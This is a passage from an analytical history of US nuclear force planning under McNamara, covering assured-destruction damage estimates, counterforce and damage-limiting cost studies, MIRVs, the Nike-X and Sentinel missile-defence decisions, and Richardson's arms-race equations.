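| Delivered warheads | Deaths (millions) | Share of population | Share of industry | Added deaths per 100 warheads (millions) | Added industry per 100 warheads (points) |
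|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25 | 11% | 50% | 25 | 50 |
| 200 | 46 | 19% | 65% | 21 | 15 |
| 400 | 68 | 28% | 74% | 11 | 4.5 |
| 800 | 94 | 39% | 77% | 6.5 | 0.75 |
| 1,200 | 109 | 45% | 79% | 3.75 | 0.5 |
| 1,600 | 118 | 49% | 80% | 2.25 | 0.25 |

Enthoven and Smith later published somewhat higher estimates. According to the Office of the Historian, they estimated that 100 delivered megatons would kill 15 percent of the population and destroy 59 percent of industry, and that 200 would kill 21 percent and destroy 72 percent. By these estimates, 200 megatons was already enough to meet the lower end of the later standard.

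Returns diminish because the first warheads go to the largest cities. The ten largest Soviet cities had 25 percent of the country's industry and 8 percent of its people. The hundred largest had 64 percent of the industry and 24 percent of the people, and the next hundred added only 9 percentage points of industry and 6 of population. The Department of Defense noted that beyond about 850 warheads, the United States would be attacking towns of fewer than 20,000 people.

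McNamara drew attention to 400 warheads, where many later writers have seen a "knee" in the damage curve. The curve for industry does bend there, since each additional hundred warheads destroys another 4.5 percent of Soviet industry between 200 and 400 warheads, but less than one percent between 400 and 800.

The curve for deaths barely has a knee, though. Each time the number of warheads doubles, from 100 up to 1,600, the attack kills another 21 to 26 million people. The deaths added by each extra warhead fall at about the same rate throughout, so someone who looked only at deaths would have no more reason to stop at 400 than at 200 or 800.

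The number of delivered warheads needed to meet the 25 percent standard also depends on what the Soviet Union does. Interpolating between the rows of the table gives about 330 warheads to kill a quarter of the population. The memorandum's estimates for a Soviet Union with a nationwide programme of fallout shelters raise that to about 560.

Planners converted warheads of different yields into equivalent megatons with the two-thirds-power rule, under which a 100-kiloton warhead counts as about 0.215. Four hundred equivalent megatons could be 400 one-megaton warheads, about 86 ten-megaton warheads with a total yield of 860 megatons, or about 1,860 warheads of 100 kilotons with a total yield of 186 megatons. Brookings' *How Much Was Enough* lists McNamara's 400 next to other official estimates, including General Maxwell Taylor's statement in 1960 that "a few hundred" missiles could deter the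 Soviet Union. Taylor was counting missiles, while McNamara was counting equivalent megatons delivered, so their estimates differ more than they appear to.

McKinzie, Cochran and colleagues (2001) used modern population maps to recalculate the requirement in *The U.S. Nuclear War Plan*, a study for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group. They found that 51 warheads of 475 kilotons each could threaten a quarter of Russia's population. Threatening the same share would take 124 warheads for the United States and 368 for China. The Russian figure is about 31 equivalent megatons, a tenth of what the 1964 table implies.

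Some of the difference is due to population, since Russia had 152 million people in 1999 and the Soviet Union in the 1964 table had 240 million. But McKinzie and colleagues also counted everyone within nine kilometres of each explosion, where they expected mass fires, and assumed that every warhead would arrive. They tested the effect of fire separately by simulating an attack with the 192 warheads of a single Trident submarine. The simulated attack killed 54 million people if mass fires broke out, 35 million on a standard blast model, and 18 million if everyone was in a reinforced-concrete building. A quarter of the population would be 38 million, so one submarine meets McNamara's standard only if the fire model is right. Even so, the number of warheads needed is far smaller than any arsenal the United States deployed in the 1960s.

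### How large a force delivers 400?

All these figures are for weapons that reach their targets. The 1964 memorandum named four rates that determine how many do. The alert rate, a, is the share of the force that is ready to fire at once. The survival rate, s, is the share of those weapons that an enemy attack leaves in working order. Reliability, r, is the chance that a surviving weapon launches, flies and detonates as planned, and the penetration rate, p, is the chance that it gets past enemy defences. To deliver 400 weapons, a country needs a total of

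N = 400 / (a × s × r × p).

The government has kept many of the individual rates for survival, reliability and penetration secret, but the combined rate can be calculated from published totals. In the 1961 memorandum, the recommended 1967 force had 4,180 weapons on alert. It would deliver 3,028 of them in the optimistic case, 1,508 in the median case and 638 in the pessimistic case, which gives combined rates of about 72, 36 and 15 percent.

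The November 1966 *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson* puts the cost of Minuteman II payload at $4.5 million per thousand pounds owned, $6.2 million per thousand pounds on alert and reliable, and $6.9 million per thousand pounds that would also survive a light Soviet attack. By these figures, 65 percent of the payload owned (4.5/6.9) would be on alert, reliable, and able to survive such an attack.

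| Force and assumptions | Share that gets through | Weapons needed for 400 |
|---|---|---|
| All weapons on alert, optimistic (1961) | 72% | 552 |
| All weapons on alert, median (1961) | 36% | 1,109 |
| All weapons on alert, pessimistic (1961) | 15% | 2,621 |
| Minuteman, light Soviet attack (1966) | 65% | 613 |
| Minuteman, heavy Soviet attack (1966) | 7% | 5,511 |
| Polaris, light or heavy attack (1966) | 45% | 896 |

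The two sets of rates are not quite comparable, because the 1961 rates leave out weapons that are not on alert and the 1966 rates leave out Soviet defences. But both show that a goal of 400 delivered weapons can justify a force of about 550 or one of more than 5,000. The Minuteman figures are especially sensitive to the size of the Soviet attack. Minuteman was much cheaper than Polaris if the attack was light, but Polaris cost about half as much per surviving pound if the attack was heavy.

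By these estimates the United States already had more than it needed for assured destruction. In 1964 the Department of Defense calculated how many weapons it would take to attack 150 cities, containing a quarter of the Soviet population and two-thirds of Soviet industry, using only one kind of weapon. Against existing Soviet defences, it would have needed 540 Minuteman missiles, 640 Polaris missiles or 160 B-52 bombers with a new air-to-ground missile. Admiral Burke had proposed the same number of Polaris missiles. The United States was building 1,000 Minuteman and 656 Polaris missiles and keeping its bombers. If it fired all the authorised missiles at cities after absorbing a first strike, they would kill 105 million people.

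### Planning for more than the expected threat

McNamara wanted more than this mainly so that assured destruction would not depend on the likeliest estimate of Soviet forces. His staff therefore also tested it against pessimistic estimates. The case for Minuteman depended on assuming pessimistic conditions. Gordon pointed out that under expected conditions, the United States could meet the November 1963 standard in 1969 with no Minuteman missiles, since its other forces would kill half the Soviet population.

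These combined several pieces of bad luck. An unsigned official comment on the Pentagon's paper of August 1963, which the Office of the Historian has published, counted six. They included Soviet missile defences and fallout shelters, a Soviet force at the top of the predicted range, better Soviet accuracy, and American missiles that were less reliable and less likely to survive than expected. Even if each was as likely as the expected outcome, which the commentator thought far too generous, the chance of all six together was

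(1/2)^6 = 1/64,

or less than 2 percent. If each had a one-in-five chance, it would be about 1 in 16,000. This assumes that the six are independent. Some of them probably weren't, since a Soviet government willing to pay for missile defences might also build more missiles, but American missiles would not become less reliable as a result.

By 1966 McNamara had made this kind of insurance a regular part of planning, calling it the "higher-than-expected" or "greater-than-expected" threat. In the worst case he thought worth hedging against, the Soviet Union would build a missile defence with more than 4,000 reliable interceptors by 1972. It would also put six accurate warheads on each of its large SS-9 missiles, making them much more dangerous to Minuteman. McNamara called the combination "unlikely, but possible". It would cost the Soviet Union about $30 billion over five years, some 40 percent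 more than it was then spending on strategic forces. American intelligence had seen no sign of a Soviet programme for multiple warheads.

If each interceptor could stop one warhead, 4,000 of them could in principle absorb a whole force of 1,700 single-warhead missiles. McNamara therefore recommended decoys and other devices to confuse the defence, and new missiles carrying several warheads that could go to separate targets: Poseidon for 31 submarines and Minuteman III for 400 silos. But he turned down extra Poseidon submarines, a new land missile, missile-carrying surface ships and a defence for the Minuteman silos. The required damage had not risen since 1964. All the growth came from a lower guess at how many American warheads would get through, and a cautious planner can always lower that guess further.

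### Where the numbers came from

McNamara did not derive the 25 percent from evidence about Soviet leaders. He said only that such losses would be "intolerable punishment to any industrialized nation", which should include the United States. The same memorandum estimated that 100 Soviet ten-megaton warheads would kill 88 million Americans but destroy only 39 percent of American industry. Because the industrial losses fell short of McNamara's standard, the standard implied that the Soviet Union could not count on deterring the United States with 100 such warheads, though it is hard to imagine a president who would not have been deterred by them.

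The damage curve is a better explanation, at least for the 400 warheads. It gave McNamara a respectable reason not to pay for 800. But the curve flattens because the attacker runs out of large cities, which has little to do with what Soviet leaders feared, so he could not use it to work out whether 100 delivered warheads, or ten, would have been enough to deter them.

People who worked with McNamara gave a third explanation, that he needed a way to refuse the Air Force. William Kaufmann, one of his top aides, described this in a 1996 interview quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In the Shadow of MAD* (2001). In June 1962 McNamara had said publicly that the United States should aim at enemy forces rather than cities in a nuclear war. The Strategic Air Command then asked for some 10,000 Minuteman missiles, and McNamara kept asking Kaufmann, "What's the ceiling on this thing?" Assured destruction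 gave him a ceiling, and Kaufmann called it "a device to try to fend off the Air Force, primarily", and also "a white lie". According to the magazine, McNamara's staff wanted the bombers, the land missiles and the submarines each to be able to deliver 400 megatons, so the ceiling still allowed three forces that could do the same job.

McGeorge Bundy gave a similar account of the Minuteman force in his 1988 history of nuclear decisions. In a passage that Arms Control Wonk quotes, he wrote that McNamara settled on 1,000 missiles as "a number that Congress would find acceptably large", not one he could show to be strategically necessary. Some critics thought fewer would do, but the politically important alternatives were the Air Force's, which ranged from 2,400 to 10,000.

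The documents support both men, though they were speaking decades later, when it was easier to be candid and perhaps tempting to sound worldly. In 1961, when the official purpose was still to attack Soviet forces, McNamara planned 1,100 Minuteman missiles in silos by 1969 and another 100 on mobile launchers. In 1963, when the purpose had become assured destruction, he still wanted 1,200 by 1969. The 1963 commentator noticed that the total of land and submarine missiles had stayed near 2,000 for three years while the Pentagon's emphasis moved from counterforce to damage limitation to assured destruction. He suspected that the services would accept no fewer. He predicted that Enthoven would "change the rationale of the DOD figures without changing the figures" in response to his criticism.

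The estimates for pessimistic conditions also make it look as though McNamara fitted the standard to the force he already wanted, although the close match could be a coincidence. In August 1963, his staff estimated that a force with 1,200 Minuteman missiles would kill 30 percent of the Soviet population and destroy 51 percent of Soviet industry under those conditions. In November, he set the standard at 30 and 50 percent. By then his staff had revised their estimates, and 1,000 missiles would achieve the same 30 and 51 percent, but he still recommended 1,200.

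The other 200 missiles were cut in the next round of budgets. The 1964 memorandum put their cost at $1.3 billion over five years, and McNamara's analysis found the country could do without them. Secretary of State Dean Rusk, in *Letter From Secretary of State Rusk to Secretary of Defense McNamara*, worried mainly about the allies. He could "readily imagine" that the effect on limiting damage in Western Europe would be negligible, but Washington had repeatedly assured the Europeans that American forces covered the targets that threatened them. By 1966 the programme stood at 1,000 missiles.

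The standard was partly a bargaining device, but McNamara used it to hold Minuteman to well under half of what the Air Force had wanted for 1967. It was a standard for buying weapons, and the officers who planned their use did not adopt it. General Russell Dougherty, who later headed the Strategic Air Command, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that "we never targeted cities" and that the Air Force's philosophy "has always been counterforce". The first claim is hard to reconcile with a 1961 target list that included 200 urban-industrial aim points, but it is a fair indication of how the Air Force saw its job.

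## Why did the force keep growing after it was judged sufficient?

By 1964, the United States had more than enough weapons for assured destruction, according to the Department of Defense's own estimates. It stopped adding missile launchers a few years later, but the number of warheads kept rising, partly because planners were cautious and partly because much of the government still wanted to be able to destroy Soviet nuclear forces.

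### The case for counterforce

Supporters of counterforce wanted it for reasons beyond saving lives if deterrence failed. According to an article in Air & Space Forces Magazine, the Air Force believed counterforce would also deter an enemy, by threatening his military force with certain destruction, and would help to end a war on favourable terms.

McNamara accepted part of this reasoning. In his 1966 force memorandum, *Recommended FY68–72 Strategic Offensive and Defensive Forces*, he called a surprise attack in normal times especially unlikely. He thought Soviet leaders might instead start a nuclear war out of fear of an American first strike, as part of a massive attack on Western Europe, or to avoid losing a limited war. In each case they would want to save as much of their own society as possible, so they might aim many of their weapons at American forces.

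If a Soviet first strike spared American cities, a president who could reply only by destroying Soviet cities would be inviting the destruction of his own. This mattered most for the allies. After an invasion of West Germany, a threat to destroy Soviet airfields and missile sites is easier to believe than a threat to destroy Moscow, because carrying it out would leave Soviet leaders with something to lose.

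### The Ann Arbor speech

McNamara made the argument publicly at the University of Michigan on 9 June 1962. In *McNamara's "No Cities" Speech* (1962), he said the goal in a nuclear war should be "destruction of the enemy's military forces, not of his civilian population". In a longer extract, *"No Cities" Speech by Sec. of Defense McNamara*, he added that the alliance could keep a large striking force in reserve even after a massive surprise attack. The reserve would threaten Soviet cities, giving Soviet leaders a reason to spare American ones.

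He soon played the idea down. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the speech caused a furor because people feared that planning for a limited nuclear war would make one more likely. Another reason was that the Air Force used the doctrine to ask for more Minuteman missiles.

Neither of these reasons shows that the doctrine was wrong. Its more basic problem was that an American warhead could destroy a Soviet missile only if the missile was still in its silo. If the Soviet Union had already fired, much of the retaliation would hit empty silos. Counterforce would therefore save the most lives if the United States fired first, and Soviet leaders could work this out. By 1966 McNamara thought they saw American forces as a potential first-strike threat.

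### How many lives a dollar could save

In 1964 Pentagon analysts tried to calculate what it would cost to limit the damage from a Soviet attack. Glenn Kent led the work for Harold Brown, the Director of Defense Research and Engineering. The first report, *Damage Limiting* (January 1964), compared fallout and blast shelters, missile and bomber defences around the same cities, and strikes on Soviet missiles before launch. For each budget, the analysts looked for the mix that would save the most people or industry. They assumed that Soviet planners knew where the defences were and could attack or avoid them, whichever did more damage.

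The table gives their results for 400 Soviet missiles attacking cities while other weapons hit military targets. The last column converts the gain at each step into a number of people, using the projected 1970 population of 210 million.

| Programme | Total cost | Population surviving | Added survivors per added $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | $0 | 30% | – |
| Basic fallout shelters, 70 million spaces | $0.07 billion | 38% | 240,000 |
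| Better fallout shelters, 230 million spaces | $5.8 billion | 52% | 5,100 |
| The same shelters, with 15 areas defended | $15.1 billion | 58% | 1,400 |
| The same shelters, with 30 areas defended | $23.2 billion | 62% | 1,000 |
| The same shelters, with 60 areas defended | $35.9 billion | 66% | 660 |

Fallout shelters were clearly the best value. After those, blast shelters saved about as many people per dollar as missile defence, but the analysts preferred missile defence because it also saved factories.

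Strikes on Soviet forces saved more lives per dollar than missile and bomber defences in one example from the 1964 studies. The example assumed that the Soviet Union had 750 missiles and the United States spent $28 billion. About $7.4 billion paid for roughly 1,000 Minuteman missiles aimed at Soviet missile sites. These would save about 15 percent of the population beyond those saved by shelters, or about 4,300 people per million dollars. Missile and bomber defences costing $14.9 billion would save about 10 percent, or 1,400 people per million dollars. This is the best quantitative argument for counterforce in either of the 1964 studies, but it depends on hitting the Soviet missiles before they are launched. The analysts also assumed that the Soviet Union would put three missiles at each site, which made them easier to destroy.

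### The cost-exchange ratio

The Soviet Union could respond by building more missiles, so the analysts also calculated a cost-exchange ratio:

(added cost to the defender of keeping the same share alive) ÷ (cost to the attacker of the added weapons).

If the ratio is above one, the attacker can cancel the defender's gain for less than the defender must pay to restore it.

The January study gives figures for an example. The Soviet Union starts with 600 missiles that cost $20 million each. The United States can locate and attack 500 of them, but not the other 100, which are on submarines or at unknown sites. The Soviet Union then adds 150 more that the United States cannot attack. Finally, it spreads out its land missiles so that each has its own site.

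| Soviet force | Soviet cost | US cost to save 60% of industry | US cost to save 70% of industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 locatable and 100 not, three per site | $12 billion | $11 billion | $22 billion |
| 500 locatable and 250 not, three per site | $15 billion | $27 billion | $49 billion |
| 500 locatable and 250 not, one per site | $15 billion | $39 billion | $65 billion |

Saving 70 percent of industry corresponds to saving about 75 percent of the population. To maintain that level after the first change, the United States has to spend $27 billion more to offset $3 billion of Soviet spending, a ratio of nine to one. At the 60 percent level, the ratio is a little over five to one. Spreading out the missiles adds another $16 billion to the American cost at the 70 percent level, and in the model it costs the Soviet Union nothing.

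The analysts put the cost of one more reliable Soviet missile at $25 million. Offsetting it at the 70 percent level would take $260 million of defences around American cities, because the United States could stop the extra missiles only when they arrived. A more modest goal was much cheaper. If the Soviet Union kept three missiles at each site, the United States could save half its industry and 62 percent of its people by spending about 90 cents for every dollar the Soviets spent.

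In September the analysts finished a broader comparison, the Director of Defense Research and Engineering's *A Summary Study of Strategic Offensive and Defensive Forces of the U.S. and USSR* (1964). It drew on new work by the three services and the Office of Civil Defense, and added interceptor aircraft and anti-submarine forces. The results were more encouraging. To keep 70 percent of Americans alive, the United States would have to spend between 75 cents and $1.50 for each dollar the Soviet Union spent. Keeping 85 percent alive would take $1.20 to $2.20. The analysts concluded that the United States could limit damage significantly "within reasonable costs".

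However, the main cases assumed that the United States struck first, while every Soviet land missile was still in its silo, and that Soviet submarines were fairly unsophisticated. In one comparison, $54.5 billion of American spending kept 80 percent of the population alive if the United States struck first, but only 56 percent if the Soviet Union struck first and fired everything at American cities. Kent later concluded that the Soviet Union could overwhelm any such programme for less than the programme cost. His conclusion fits the January figures for high survival better than it fits the September study as a whole.

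In 1966 McNamara compared the cost of defending American society with the cost to the Soviet Union of overcoming that defence. He considered two programmes of missile defence, bomber defence and shelters, one costing about $10 billion and the other about $20 billion. The Soviet Union could regain its ability to destroy American society with 200 large mobile missiles against the first programme, for about $10 billion, or 650 against the second, for about $20 billion. Equal costs did not by themselves rule out a defence, since the United States was richer and could have chosen to outspend the Soviet Union. But McNamara thought Soviet leaders would "almost surely" offset an American defence, so both countries would have spent a great deal and been about as exposed as before. He turned down the Joint Chiefs' request to deploy a missile defence that year.

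### Why the target list has no end

Admiral Burke had objected that a list of military targets, unlike his own, had no limit. Each new silo adds a target, and the number of warheads needed rises faster than the number of silos.

The September analysts assumed that each arriving American warhead had a 60 percent chance of destroying a silo. At that rate, one warhead per silo leaves 40 percent of the silos standing on average, two leave 16 percent, three leave 6.4 percent, and four leave 2.6 percent. To leave only 20 silos intact on average, the United States would need about 525 arriving warheads against 200 silos, about 1,350 against 400, and about 3,230 against 800. The requirement grows faster than the number of silos because leaving the same 20 means destroying a larger percentage of a larger force.

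A force can have a more modest goal than destroying every silo. The September analysts found that if more accurate warheads each had a 90 percent chance of destroying a silo, a second warhead on the same silo would cost ten times as much per unit of Soviet payload destroyed as the first. They thought one warhead per silo was often good value and a second usually was not. This is a reason to stop adding warheads per silo, but the total number of warheads still grows with the number of silos, and so does the number of silos that survive.

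The analysts also worked out how a sensible Soviet planner would respond. If the United States had few warheads, he should build large missiles, which carry payload more cheaply. If it had many, he should build more and smaller missiles, so that each American warhead destroyed less. With $12 billion to spend and 1,000 reliable American warheads to face, he could preserve about 700,000 pounds of payload if each missile carried 6,000 pounds, but only 400,000 if each carried 30,000.

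Soviet planners seem to have reached a similar conclusion. By 1966 the Soviet Union was deploying the SS-11, a relatively small missile, in protected and dispersed silos. McNamara took this as a sign that the Soviets wanted to protect their forces from an American first strike. He estimated that they had between 168 and 218 protected launchers for intercontinental missiles that year, and would have 465 to 550 in 1968 and 630 to 900 in 1971.

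The Soviet Union could also strengthen its silos. In *United States Counterforce Nuclear Weapon Capabilities*, Leitenberg (1985) gives the example of a missile of moderate accuracy and yield that seriously threatens a silo built to withstand 300 pounds per square inch of blast pressure but is probably useless against one built to withstand 2,000. A counterforce goal is therefore relative and demanding, because the rival can raise the requirement simply by protecting its own retaliatory force.

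### Speeches, budgets and war plans

Assured destruction did not remove this goal from American policy, because it governed only part of that policy. Njolstad (1994), in *In Search of Superiority*, separates what officials say about strategy from the criteria they use to buy weapons and the plans they make for using them. He calls these declaratory, acquisition and employment policy. (He also treats the way forces are deployed as a separate matter.)

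Declaratory policy changed most. In 1962 McNamara spoke of sparing Soviet cities, and in 1967 he told the public that the United States must have "an actual and a credible assured-destruction capability".

McNamara was already using a list of aiming points to guide weapons purchases in early 1962, according to a declassified paper, *Philosophy of the Secretary of Defense on Nuclear War*. Under the later policy of assured destruction, fewer aiming points could justify a purchase.

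The war plans changed much less. Njolstad traces their priorities to 1949, when planners began to add Soviet nuclear forces to a list that had been mainly cities. The first priority became destroying the forces that could deliver nuclear weapons against the West, followed by war industry and then armies moving towards Western Europe. Leitenberg concluded from declassified records that American targeting had been essentially counterforce since the early 1950s. Even the 1966 memorandum, which judged the force by assured destruction, kept the newer bomber-carried Hound Dog missiles. Their main job in the war plan was to attack air defences and lesser airfields.

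A force bought for one purpose could serve another because missiles can be bought before their targets are chosen. Because McNamara had planned for pessimistic conditions, many weapons would be left over for military targets if the Soviet attack was weaker than he feared, or if the United States fired first. He acknowledged that the United States would achieve "a substantial Damage-Limiting capability" even if it sought only assured destruction. The difference between the speeches and the war plans therefore caused little trouble until someone asked for more weapons.

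### Brown's objection

Brown, for whom the analysts had prepared the 1964 studies, was Secretary of the Air Force by 1967. That year he wrote to McNamara that the Pentagon had become too theoretical. In his memorandum, *Deterrence of Strategic Nuclear War, and Damage Limiting*, he argued that Soviet leaders would compare both the losses on each side and the military power each had left. In a future crisis like the one over Cuba in 1962, a threat to kill 20 percent of the Soviet population might not deter them if the United States would lose 80 percent. They might expect to recover and use their remaining nuclear forces to dominate Europe's industry.

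Brown proposed a different criterion, that Soviet losses should be at least as severe as American losses and that the surviving military balance should not favour the Soviet Union. He was less sure of the second part and acknowledged arguments on both sides.

Brown also asked what a president would do once a war began. He thought destroying Soviet cities would be "our poorest choice", and that the United States would probably hold that threat in reserve while using its forces to limit the damage the Soviet Union could do to American cities. This was close to the doctrine McNamara had announced at Ann Arbor five years earlier. A force designed for this purpose, Brown wrote, could look very different from one designed to preserve assured destruction against an unexpectedly large Soviet threat.

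Brown was right that assured destruction did not tell a president how to fight a war or whether to carry out the threat. His claim about deterrence had less support, because he offered no evidence that Soviet leaders would accept losing 20 percent of their population, nearly 50 million people, because the United States would suffer more. His criterion would also have replaced a threshold goal with a relative one. If the Soviet Union adopted the same rule, both countries could be satisfied only if their losses were exactly equal.

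### Multiple warheads

The largest increase came from missiles that each carried several separately aimed warheads, known as multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs). McNamara bought these missiles as insurance against a Soviet missile defence.

The September analysts had already estimated the cost of overcoming such a defence, assuming that the Soviet Union would spend $2 million for each object it shot down. A thousand pounds of American payload could carry five 100-kiloton warheads, which would cost the Soviet Union $10 million to stop. Putting that payload on new Polaris missiles cost the United States about $7 million. The United States could therefore add warheads for less than the Soviet Union would spend to stop them, the same cost advantage for the attacker that made American cities hard to protect.

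MIRVs also made counterforce cheaper, as the analysts had pointed out in 1964. A missile with one warhead can destroy one silo at most, however accurate it is, but a missile with several accurate warheads may destroy several. Smaller warheads can do this if they land closer to the target. In the analysts' model, the chance that a silo survives one shot is

0.5^(L²/CEP²),

where L is the distance at which the explosion destroys the silo, and CEP, the usual measure of accuracy, is the radius within which half the warheads land. L grows with the cube root of the explosive yield. Halving the CEP therefore improves the odds as much as multiplying the yield by eight. The analysts expected that by the mid-1970s a warhead weighing 1,000 pounds or less could have a 90 percent chance of destroying a protected silo.

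The number of launchers gave no sign of the change. McNamara's 1966 tables listed 1,054 land-based launchers for 1968 and 1,045 for 1971, with 656 on submarines in both years. But each of the 400 planned Minuteman III missiles would carry three warheads, and each Poseidon missile on the 31 converted submarines usually carried about ten. Before the conversion, 1,000 Minuteman and 656 Polaris missiles could attack 1,656 separate targets. Afterwards the same number of launchers could attack about 6,900:

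600 + (400 × 3) + (31 × 16 × 10) + (10 × 16) = 6,920.

The last term is for the ten submarines that would keep their Polaris missiles.

Actual totals are harder to compare because they include bombers and reflect other changes. In a 1979 interview that Leitenberg quotes, Henry Kissinger, Nixon's former national security adviser, recalled that the United States had about 2,000 strategic weapons in 1962 and 7,000 to 8,000 in 1973. Most of the Minuteman force was built after 1962, so MIRVs account for only part of the increase. By January 1980 the Defense Department counted 9,200.

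Not all the new warheads threatened silos. Poseidon's were small and not very accurate, which made them better suited to airfields, radars and other unprotected targets. Still, MIRVs appealed both to officials who wanted more confidence in assured destruction and to officers who wanted to cover more military targets, so the government could buy them without deciding which purpose mattered more.

McNamara, already worried about what Soviet MIRVs could do to Minuteman, considered how the American programme would look to an extremely cautious Soviet planner. If the Soviet Union put its money into missile defence and MIRVs for its SS-9 missiles, and the United States struck first, that planner might expect the surviving Soviet missiles to kill less than 10 percent of Americans, well below the 25 percent McNamara had thought necessary to deter the Soviet Union. He expected Soviet leaders who found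 this unacceptable would have to spread out their missiles further, defend them or make them mobile.

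## Did each side's build-up cause the other's?

By 1967 Robert McNamara had come to think that the United States and the Soviet Union were arming largely because of each other. In a speech in San Francisco on 18 September, quoted in Krepon's *Action, Reaction* (Arms Control Wonk, 2014), he said that a build-up on either side, or even a realistic possibility of one, would "necessarily trigger reactions on the other side", whatever the two governments intended. He called this the "action-reaction phenomenon" and said that it fuelled the arms race. If he was right, American weapons had helped to create the Soviet threat that justified buying them. In the same speech he announced that the United States would build a missile defence, although he had spent a year warning that missile defences would provoke the Soviet Union.

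### The Nike-X memorandum

McNamara had given the warning in December 1966, in a draft memorandum to President Johnson about Nike-X, the Army's planned missile defence. Its Spartan interceptors would attack warheads above the atmosphere, up to 400 nautical miles away, and its Sprint interceptors would attack those that got through, within about 25 miles. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to cover the whole country with Spartan and put Sprint around 25 cities. McNamara replied that the Soviet Union "would be forced to react" by adding offensive missiles.

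He assumed that Soviet leaders, like American ones, wanted to be able to retaliate after absorbing a first strike. They would therefore ask how many Americans their surviving missiles could kill if the United States struck first. If an American defence reduced this number below what they thought would deter Washington, they would need more missiles.

His staff estimated American deaths in 1976 with and without a Soviet response. Posture A, roughly what the Joint Chiefs wanted, was the $10 billion programme that the Soviet Union could offset with 200 mobile missiles. Posture B, the $20 billion programme, would protect 50 cities and use almost seven times as many Sprint interceptors as Posture A, but the Soviet Union could offset it with 650 mobile missiles.

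| American deaths (millions) | Soviets strike first, no Soviet response | Soviets strike first, after response | US strikes first, no Soviet response | US strikes first, after response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new defence | 100 | 100 | 80 | 80 |
| Posture A | 15 | 90 | 15 | 75 |
| Posture B | 10 | 75 | 5 | 70 |

McNamara concluded that the defence would not reduce the damage "in any meaningful sense", even though it would cut estimated deaths from 100 million to 75 million. But that estimate assumed that the interceptors would work well against a large attack, which nobody had tested. He also expected the systems to cost 50 to 100 percent more than estimated, and predicted that unprotected cities would demand protection until the country had spent about $40 billion over ten years.

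Whether the Soviet Union could afford to respond depended on how many American deaths its leaders thought they needed to threaten. The staff calculated this for the mobile missiles.

| American deaths that Soviet leaders think will deter (millions) | US defence spending offset by $1 of Soviet spending |
|---|---|
| 22 | $4.00 |
| 33 | $2.00 |
| 44 | $1.00 |
| 55 | $0.80 |
| 66 | $0.60 |

The Soviets could cancel the American defence for a quarter of its cost if 22 million deaths were enough for them. If they insisted on 66 million, they would have to spend five dollars for every three the United States spent, with a smaller economy. McNamara called the Soviet response a "virtual certainty", but he had inferred the Soviets' goal from his own.

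McNamara had better evidence that the United States reacted to the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union was building a missile defence around Moscow, and the United States had already sped up the Poseidon missile programme and approved multiple warheads to get through it. McNamara expected 96 interceptor launchers around Moscow by about 1971, or perhaps 128. American intelligence was also watching a second system, named after Tallinn, and could not agree whether it was meant to shoot down missiles or bombers. McNamara planned on the assumption that some kind of missile defence would protect the major Soviet cities by the early 1970s. Tallinn turned out to be an air-defence system, and the Soviet Union finished only 64 launchers at Moscow, so the United States had reacted in large part to missile defences that never existed.

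### Why Washington built a defence anyway

The U.S. Department of Defense's *Production and Deployment of the NIKE-X* (1966), an earlier draft dated 2 December, advised against deploying Nike-X for any purpose. According to the draft, there was no hurry because China would need longer to build a significant missile force than the United States would need to build a defence. Four days later, McNamara and the Joint Chiefs still disagreed on five major issues, including missile defence, according to *Notes on Meeting with the President in Austin, Texas, December 6, 1966* (1966).

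The later draft recommended a "light" system for about $4 billion. McNamara's staff estimated that if China attacked with 25 missiles, the system would reduce American deaths from 5 million to none, and if China attacked with 75, from 10 million to 1 million. The system might also stop an accidental launch and protect some Minuteman silos. Both drafts cite the same evidence about China's missiles, so new intelligence doesn't explain the change.

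Domestic politics probably explains the American move towards missile defence. Congress had already voted $168 million for production, which the administration had not requested. McNamara warned Johnson that most Americans would at first want a defence "if for no other reason than the Soviets are deploying such a system". In January 1967 Johnson put off deployment while he sought talks with Moscow. At the Glassboro summit in New Jersey that June, McNamara argued against missile defences over lunch with the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin. Kosygin was "bemused", according to the National Security Archive's *Strategic Stability During Middle Cold War* (2021), and no agreement followed.

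In September McNamara therefore had to argue against a large defence and for a small one. He said that a heavy system would strongly motivate the Soviet Union to cancel it out, and that the United States would go ahead with a small one designed against China (U.S. Department of Defense, *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment*, 1967). He named the small system Sentinel at a press conference (transcript in LBJ Library, 2025). Nike-X would continue separately as research into protecting cities from large attacks.

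TIME's *The Missing Card* described Sentinel as Johnson's usual middle course, between no defence and a thick one, and reported that critics attacked it as both too little and too much. One critic in The New York Review of Books called Sentinel a surrender to Johnson and a "victory of politics over reason". A newspaper editorial, *The Wrong Race*, argued that Soviet leaders would not need Sentinel as a pretext if they wanted to keep racing for their own political reasons.

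The Moscow defence helped bring about Sentinel, though not in the way McNamara's theory described. The military answer to a Soviet defence is an offensive missile that can get through it, and an American defence does nothing to counter a Soviet one. Sentinel was closer to imitation, and the pressure for it came through Congress and public opinion.

### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British meteorologist and pacifist, had written down a mathematical version of this idea between the world wars. Let x and y be the yearly arms spending of two countries. Richardson supposed that they change over time like this:

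dx/dt = r₁y − c₁x + g₁

dy/dt = r₂x − c₂y + g₂

The left-hand sides are the rates at which spending rises or falls. The reaction terms, r₁ and r₂, measure how strongly each country responds to the other's spending. The restraint terms, c₁ and c₂, measure how strongly the burden of each country's own spending holds it back. The constants g₁ and g₂ stand for grievances or ambitions that would make a country arm even if its rival had no weapons, or for goodwill when they are negative.

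Spending stops changing when both right-hand sides are zero. Solving for x gives

x* = (c₂g₁ + r₁g₂) / (c₁c₂ − r₁r₂),

and swapping the subscripts gives y*. To find out whether spending moves towards this point or away from it, let u and v be the distances of x and y from x* and y*. The grievances cancel, leaving

du/dt = r₁v − c₁u and dv/dt = r₂u − c₂v.

If both distances change in proportion to e^(λt), then λ must satisfy (λ + c₁)(λ + c₂) = r₁r₂, which is the same as

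λ² + (c₁ + c₂)λ + (c₁c₂ − r₁r₂) = 0.

This has two real solutions, which add up to −(c₁ + c₂), a negative number, and multiply to c₁c₂ − r₁r₂. If c₁c₂ is greater than r₁r₂, both solutions are negative and the distances shrink to nothing. If it is smaller, one solution is positive and the distances grow. So the race settles down when

c₁c₂ > r₁r₂,

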